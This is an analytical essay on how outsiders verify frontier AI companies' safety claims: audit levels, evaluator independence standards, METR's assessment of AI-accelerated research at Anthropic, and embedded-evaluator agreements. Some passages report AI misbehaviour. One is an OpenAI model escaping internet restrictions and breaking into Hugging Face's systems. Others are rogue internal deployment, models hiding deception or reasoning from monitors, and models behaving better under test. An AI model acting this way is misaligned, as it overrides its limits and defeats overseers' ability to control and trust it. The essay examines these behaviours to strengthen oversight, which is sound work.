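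At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, for instance by rerunning a sample of the company's tests, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A level 3 conclusion is very likely to be true, though a deeply suspicious party would not risk much on it. Level 4 is meant for parties who expect cheating, as in agreements between the United States and China. Its methods include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

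They recommend level 1 as a baseline for every company whose models are within about a year of the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they called level 1 the peak of current practice and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, but suggested that both might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on far more than model access, but it addressed a single question, while a level 2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

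The higher levels examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of the firm. A company may control its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal version with broader permissions, or a large customer uses one with fewer guardrails. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

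The scale is useful mainly because it makes auditors state their assumptions. Its costs and dates are much less certain, as the authors acknowledge. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit if companies had to commission more.

### Minimum conditions for an independent review

A reviewer with deep access is not much use if the company controls what the reviewer does. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit research organisation founded and chairs the forum. METR, whose staff contributed to AEF-1, describes it in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) as a standard on independence, access and transparency.

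AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Under AEF-1's independence conditions, the company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. It must state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor.

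*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the last question does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, whereas the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. METR answered "No" to the question in its November assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in the dispute over its economic research, later worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and that report's checklist does not mention his previous job. Bak-Coleman is right about the question, but METR itself disclosed the job talks, so the broader duty to disclose conflicts may have worked even though the question was too narrow.

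The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, makes similar demands for reviewers who work inside companies. It asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

### Checking evidence that cannot leave the company

If evidence is too sensitive to hand over, the company can let reviewers examine it under a confidentiality agreement, either in a secure room on its premises or on a monitored computer it supplies. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 nuclear inspectors, who also work on site. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may leak more to competitors than auditors would, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

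AI companies have begun to use embedded assessors. OpenAI announced its first in November 2026, though the value of such assessors depends heavily on the terms they work under. A company can also watch a reviewer who works on its premises. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this, because a company that learns the test questions can train its next model to answer them correctly.

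Remote queries let an outsider analyse data without seeing it. Suppose a labour ministry wants to check OpenAI's estimate of the time its AI saves users. OpenAI could give the ministry's statisticians a mock dataset with the same layout as the real one but invented entries. The statisticians would write and debug their analysis on the mock data, then send the code to OpenAI, which would run it on the real records and return only the totals. Casper and colleagues describe the same procedure for tests on a private model.

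Somebody would have to approve each query, because a series of narrow queries can reveal one person's records. Some calculations on a model's weights would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a request. The statisticians would also have to trust OpenAI to run their code on the complete data.

A secure enclave can reduce how much an evaluator and a company need to trust each other. It is a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The evaluator's questions and the company's model both go into the enclave, and neither side sees what the other put in. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. By January 2026 they had used it only on small systems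 that were not in commercial use.

Cryptography could also prove to third parties that a stated test ran on a stated model. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters calculated from all its weights. Changing even one weight would produce a different fingerprint. The evaluator does the same for the test. The enclave then loads the model and the test, checks them against the fingerprints, runs the test and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature without seeing the model or the questions.

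A company can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a purely mathematical method that does not depend on trusting a chip. The company publishes the model's answers with a proof that the fingerprinted model produced them, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. For large models, generating such proofs has taken far more computing than running the model, so the method is still being researched.

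Either kind of proof covers only a single run. It does not show that customers use the model with that fingerprint, or that the company didn't first try the test on nineteen other versions. To check which model customers use, Brundage and colleagues propose comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the one on sale, as part of a level 2 audit. Checking for earlier tries is harder, because auditors would need a complete and tamper-evident record of how the company used its computers. Such a record belongs to levels 3 and 4, and nobody has yet built one for a leading AI company.

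### Choosing the test

These methods can all show that a test result is genuine, but not that the company or the reviewer chose the right test. For example, a company could prove that its model failed a written biology exam when a regulator needed to know whether the model could coach a novice through laboratory work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks and do more to protect AI companies than people.

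Reviews built around a company's claims are especially likely to miss risks, because a company can avoid scrutiny of a risk by making no claim about it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and also judge the company against outside standards. That would catch some omissions, if whoever wrote the standards had thought of the risk.

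## What have outsiders found when they checked companies' internal research?

On 5 November 2026 METR published the fullest outside check so far of an AI company's internal research, after spending eleven weeks examining how much AI speeds up the development of new AI at Anthropic. Governments care about this because a company that uses its models to build better ones could reach the next generation before outsiders have properly tested the current one. Almost all the evidence is private, since it consists of unreleased models, internal measurements and the experience of staff.

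METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's summer models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR had done several narrower reviews earlier in the year. In February it began a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the AI agents these companies use in their own work, which carry out long tasks such as writing and running software. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", which roughly means agents running inside a company without its permission or control. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its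 conclusions. The assessment covered the month to 16 March, so the findings were two months old when METR published them in May.

Also in May, METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found the company's evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR's own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the fields that mattered, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". A regulator who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned about the inadequate evidence, METR's own tests, or the survey error.

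METR also had the more basic objection that Anthropic's argument covered AI taking over research completely but did not cover the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR addressed that possibility in its November assessment.

When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

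In October, three METR staff reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a far deeper examination, with heavy redactions by Anthropic. The lack of redactions in a review may therefore mean only that the reviewers saw little that the company didn't want published.

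### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (credit for using AI models), most of which it spent on analysing the data. Eleven weeks is long for this kind of work. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, needed three weeks at OpenAI to find vulnerabilities in its monitoring of AI agents.

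METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and could ask researchers to explain them. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. METR was therefore well placed to notice if Anthropic had misread its own data, but less able to notice if the scores themselves were wrong.

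Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and the assessment does not verify the split. Legislators might well want that figure, since it would show how much computing power a company devotes to the safety work it advertises. The episode also reveals a weakness in the arrangement, because a company that can remove questions partway through has some control over the findings without editing the report.

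The member of METR's team who had discussed a job with Anthropic turned down the company's offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was designed by the research group Epoch AI and combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. The index estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, the relevant date was the day most employees could start using them.

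If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that they had since risen by 19 points a year. METR got different ratios from different analyses.

| Analysis | Recent rate of improvement as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
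| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

The confidence interval in the first row makes the estimate look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, and not METR's choice of which models to compare. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. METR tried several, and most fitted the data about equally well. The figure for all developers, 1.4, is below the confidence interval. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

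METR's comparison starts in March 2024, and Anthropic's progress seems to have been fairly slow before late 2025. A return to a normal pace would therefore look like acceleration. The best models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so these tests can no longer measure much improvement.

The benchmark scores of unreleased models helped to settle whether Anthropic's rate of progress had risen lastingly or its models had made a one-off jump with Claude Mythos. Someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress returned to its old rate after that jump. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), calls this a valid reading of the public data but thinks the newer internal models rule it out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR concluded only that the internal models made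 a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-off jump.

Most of METR's team agreed that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but some did not. The finding also applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, and much of AI research isn't like that. A model may get much better at running experiments without getting much better at choosing them. METR also said it was uncertain how closely its benchmark results tracked broader real-world abilities.

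### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company could improve its models faster by using AI, hiring more people or buying more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. It called that judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer.

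The 80% is a share of the increase, so if the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI is then multiplying the company's speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This calculation treats the causes as separate, which they may not be (new staff use AI too), but it shows that a company can be working twice as fast as before without AI having doubled its speed.

The interviews gave METR some idea of how AI helps. One researcher said that setting up an experiment used to take a day or more, so staff left some ideas untested, but with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

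Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had already used public figures to try to answer part of the question. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is a large one, since AI can produce a lot of unnecessary code.

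In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra tried to explain how employees could feel 12 times faster while the company's models improved only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Models improve through both greater computing power and better methods. In Cotra's calculation, if each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

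Better methods depend on the amount of research work (*L*) and the computing power for experiments (*C*). Cotra used a simple model in which both matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). If *C* does not change, doubling the rate takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster.

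The estimate of ten is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the match alone shouldn't persuade anyone. Cotra called the estimate very uncertain, and it would change a lot under a different assumption about how much experiments depend on computing power. The calculation still explains why a public body should not measure a company's progress by how fast its employees feel they are working. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

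So far, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic gave its own assessment in a risk report published on 14 August, which covered events up to 15 July. In the public version, the company said its Claude models were writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because models had saturated its best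 tests.

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. According to Brinsa's account of METR's findings, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

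Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is below the threshold of 2. But the difference is only 1.5%, and METR would not have been surprised by any answer from 1.3 to 3. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell whether the company was above or below 2. Readers of the public report could learn that Anthropic was below the threshold, but not how close it was.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities uses it. According to Cotra, the version in force since July sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from more computing power or other inputs. The table of contents of Anthropic's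 *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automated AI research among the changes since February. Anthropic therefore writes the threshold, can revise it, measures its own progress towards it and decides how to describe the result.

METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the November assessment. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does.

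Some of that disagreement may arise because the two sides used different baselines. According to Benzinga's summary of the public report, Anthropic compared its pace with the pace it would have had without AI. METR's main figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace. The October estimates imply a factor of about 1.7 for the first comparison and about 2 for the second, so both statements could be true. Anyone who questions a company about such a speedup should ask which baseline it used.

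METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. Anthropic's engineers had kept working in the meantime, and a warning that late is of limited use to a government that might want to act. METR was much quicker with its main assessment, publishing it a week after finishing work at the company.

### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires filing a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The week METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra noted. This wording was much stronger than "not yet by a factor of 2", although three and a half months had passed since the August report's cut-off date.

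A prospectus is still a self-report, but investors who buy the shares can sue if it contains a materially false statement or leaves out a fact they needed, and the company can be liable even if it did not intend to mislead them. Lawyers therefore check a prospectus line by line, and the company has a strong financial reason to mention bad news. Members of the public who read a risk report have no comparable right to sue.

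Despite that pressure, a prospectus is an unreliable guide to danger. Companies list every risk they can think of, because a warning helps to protect them if something goes wrong. Anthropic wrote 90 pages on risks and said its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The SEC's staff check whether a company has disclosed what the rules require, but they don't test its models. The rules are also about what matters to investors, and a danger that would fall mostly on other people might matter little to investors.

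Investors may even welcome evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), read the original October filing as saying that the company's core business plan was to "close the loop", so that its models help to build their successors, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this. Shareholders can therefore read a warning to regulators about a threshold as a sign that the plan is working. This gave Anthropic some reason to emphasize its speed in a share offering, whereas it had more reason to be cautious about it in August.

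Cotra thinks the threshold has already been crossed. This fits METR's main estimate and its view of AI's share, but it requires some assumptions. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past, while METR's baseline may include a slow period, so progress at twice METR's baseline could fall short of twice the fastest rate. The threshold also covers overall capabilities, not only well-specified tasks. If Cotra is right, "may" is the wrong word. US courts have sometimes found that a company misled investors by describing something as a future possibility when it had already happened.

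### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

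According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also published no figures for individual stages of training. Readers can see how the benchmark estimate changes under different assumptions and argue with METR's choice of baseline, but they can't follow METR's reasoning about AI's share of the speed-up because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted it.

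They also cannot check a finding that may matter more to policy than the doubling itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know which bottlenecks METR considered. METR may have had a good reason to dismiss a shortage of computing power, for example, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic removed.

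METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. Publishing all of it would not have ended the argument, but other experts could have offered their own interpretations. With the evidence redacted, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledged.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other companies is a better reason for secrecy than companies usually have, since someone worried about a race between AI companies shouldn't want Anthropic to publish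 details that could accelerate it.

A measurement that shows exactly how AI sped up a piece of research will often show a competitor how to do the same. Anthropic would therefore have grounds to redact the most convincing parts of almost any assessment on this subject, whether they made the company look careful or reckless. Anthropic also decided which passages qualified for redaction. METR could object in public, but it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

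### How people read the findings

AP's (2026) summary of the finding left out some of METR's qualifications. It said Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary is fair, but a legislator who read only that would not know that the estimate was for well-specified tasks, or that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times.

Cotra called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. If faster research produces better models, which then speed up research again, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR published no such forecast. The extrapolation assumes that the speed-up keeps compounding, and most of the evidence on whether it will is in the part of the assessment that readers cannot see.

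Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but was less surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. Anthropic had recently published an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models. On this view, METR mostly confirmed what the companies had already said. Confirmation is still useful when the companies profit from a reputation for fast progress, and METR does not seem to have been seeking a dramatic result. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

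Brinsa thought the speed-up mattered less than how little of the evidence outsiders see and how late they see it. Lorica thought the central finding was significant despite its limits, and asked what a meaningful independent evaluation would require. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it. But he also wanted Congress to see the full report, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

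## On what terms do outside evaluators work inside AI companies?

METR could spend eleven weeks inside Anthropic only because the company agreed, and such agreements are new. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September, dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several that were previously unknown. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models remotely before release.

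### Why evaluators moved inside

By the time an outsider tests a finished model, its developer may have been using it for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how a misaligned model could, in that time, set itself running inside the company without permission or try to corrupt the model that will replace it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider with access only to the model cannot find out whether the company monitors every use of it, or how staff respond when it does something worrying. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

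An incident at OpenAI strengthened these arguments. During internal testing, the company's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo points out that a test of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate an incident. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators who already had access and knew OpenAI's systems could have started sooner and probably seen more.

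Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine how a company trains its models. In what it calls a training-run assessment, reviewers look at versions of the model saved at intermediate stages, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the company responded to warning signs. If a company notices a model deceiving its testers and trains it further until it no longer sees any deception, the extra training may have fixed the problem or taught the model to hide it. An outsider who receives only the final version cannot tell which, and may never learn about the earlier deception.

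Working on site can be safer for the company too, since sensitive material never leaves the building. But the evaluators will come across secrets that have nothing to do with their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests vetting them, supervising them, keeping them physically apart from unrelated projects and limiting what they take away. It also suggests cooling-off periods, which restrict the jobs evaluators can take after seeing a company's secrets.

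Companies may also worry that evaluators will discover something embarrassing or illegal and that a court will order its disclosure. A legislature with subpoena powers might want to use them to obtain such findings, but doing so often would give companies a reason to let fewer evaluators in.

### What company heads promised in September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who could verify that AI developers follow their own safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made this promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field.

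Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted on the subject, and the AI Evaluator Forum cites all five leaders as calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts Amodei's and Altman's statements as commitments but describes Musk and Nadella as signalling general support. It says Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement.

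The phrase "employee-like" also doesn't specify which kind of employee. An evaluator with the same access as a new sales recruit would learn little about how the company trains its models.

### The conditions evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five minimum conditions. It specifies that evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to speak candidly and one-to-one with relevant staff. The company may withhold sensitive data that belong to its customers or other third parties.

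An evaluation organisation counts as independent only if no AI company owns or governs it or has other significant business with it. It may take a fee, but not one that depends on its findings. Companies should bring in several such organisations.

On openness, the letter calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, access and working terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. The company should be allowed to redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The last condition is that evaluators are protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and keep their funding after an unflattering report.

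Some of the signatories work for METR and Transluce, which carry out these assessments, so they have experience of bad terms and an interest in improving them. The weakest part of the letter is probably the exception for intellectual property. Anthropic could argue that the exception covers most of what it removed from METR's report in November, and the letter doesn't say who would decide what counts as intellectual property.

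Three days later GovAI published its paper, which treats the same problem as a series of design choices.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All three as a minimum, with other areas to follow |
| How should they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar risk work or of senior alignment researchers |
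| How long should they stay? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
| When should assessments happen? | When the company chooses; periodically; after particular events; unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes; periodic reviews only where continuous assessment is not yet feasible |
| What should the contract cover? | Access; security; independence; legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
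| What should the public see? | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about unresolved problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or another oversight body; a government body | A senior employee, then the board or its equivalent, and eventually government if the others fail to act |

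The paper also proposes that companies give evaluators any further information they ask for, unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. After each report, the company would publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt and a plan for carrying them out. A regulator could then check six months later whether the company had followed the plan.

Continuous assessment is the most demanding recommendation, and there are good reasons for it. A company can prepare for a visit whose dates it knows, and the systems that evaluators examined in March may be gone by June. Evaluators who stay can also test whether a promised repair worked. The main danger is that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to see things as the staff do.

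### Checking stated claims

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessment on 22 September. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they rest on two definitions. A safety claim is an assertion about a model's safety that is precise enough to test against evidence. The developer should state which risks and circumstances the claim covers, what it assumes and where it stops holding. A safety case is an argument, built from several claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It must also specify what risk remains.

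OpenAI named four areas for review, starting with its safety cases. It wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety cases, and whether its training methods reward deception. Assessors would also test the company's safeguards, including whether they stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The company would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

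A week later Apollo Research published its own principles, which also organise the work around such claims. It called them a minimal starting point and warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

The attraction of this method is that both sides know in advance what would count against the company. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which the two announced in November, is built on four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's covert efforts to work against its developer's intentions:

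1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

Disproving these claims takes much less evidence than verifying them. One genuine attempt in OpenAI's records would disprove the third claim, but to verify it Apollo would need records that cover nearly all internal use. Finding no attempts in a random sample of 300 sessions would support only the claim that fewer than 1% of sessions contain one, even if the reviewers could recognise every one. Their ability to recognise attempts depends partly on the fourth claim, because if a model can hide its reasoning, records with no visible attempts are weaker evidence that it made none.

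Readers of the final reports should therefore assess the evidence for each claim separately. Apollo might show that one training method rewards bad behaviour, an important finding, without knowing what happened when OpenAI's staff used the model.

### Anthropic's terms, and the other companies

Anthropic announced its first embedded partner on the same day as the Forum's letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will lead work on testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, or any settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and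 governments deploy AI, so a public body should ask what other business it does with Anthropic before treating it as independent in the Forum's sense.

Anthropic said on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. By then, Anthropic had signed the White House accord on outside auditors.

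METR's six-person team at Anthropic has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The published terms of METR's work at Anthropic are generous by the standards of this field. Сизов (2026) reported, in the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that METR's tools are roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged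 material and information about its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike METR, which is at Anthropic by the company's invitation, these inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, and the banks cannot ask them to leave.

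Three weeks after this announcement, METR published a heavily redacted assessment under a broader rule that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The narrower categories did not apply, perhaps because the assessment had begun in August. They may not make much difference, since a company could describe a lot of its research as information about model architecture. METR's next report should show whether they do.

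Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have no comparable public agreement. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot exercise on internal AI agents in February and March. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access to, and free use of, their models. These arrangements are useful, but none gives an outside team a desk, a company laptop and permission to talk to staff.

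### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on a secure workspace, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, settling disputes and the timing of publication. The company said assessors would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment required. The four assignments differ so much that general statements about "the pilot" can easily mislead.

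Apollo Research has the broadest subject. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months on the training, testing and internal use of models. The work has two stages, and Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on its remaining questions. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training. It also promised relevant training data and test results, records of flagged behaviour, computing power for independent tests, and access to researchers who could explain the context.

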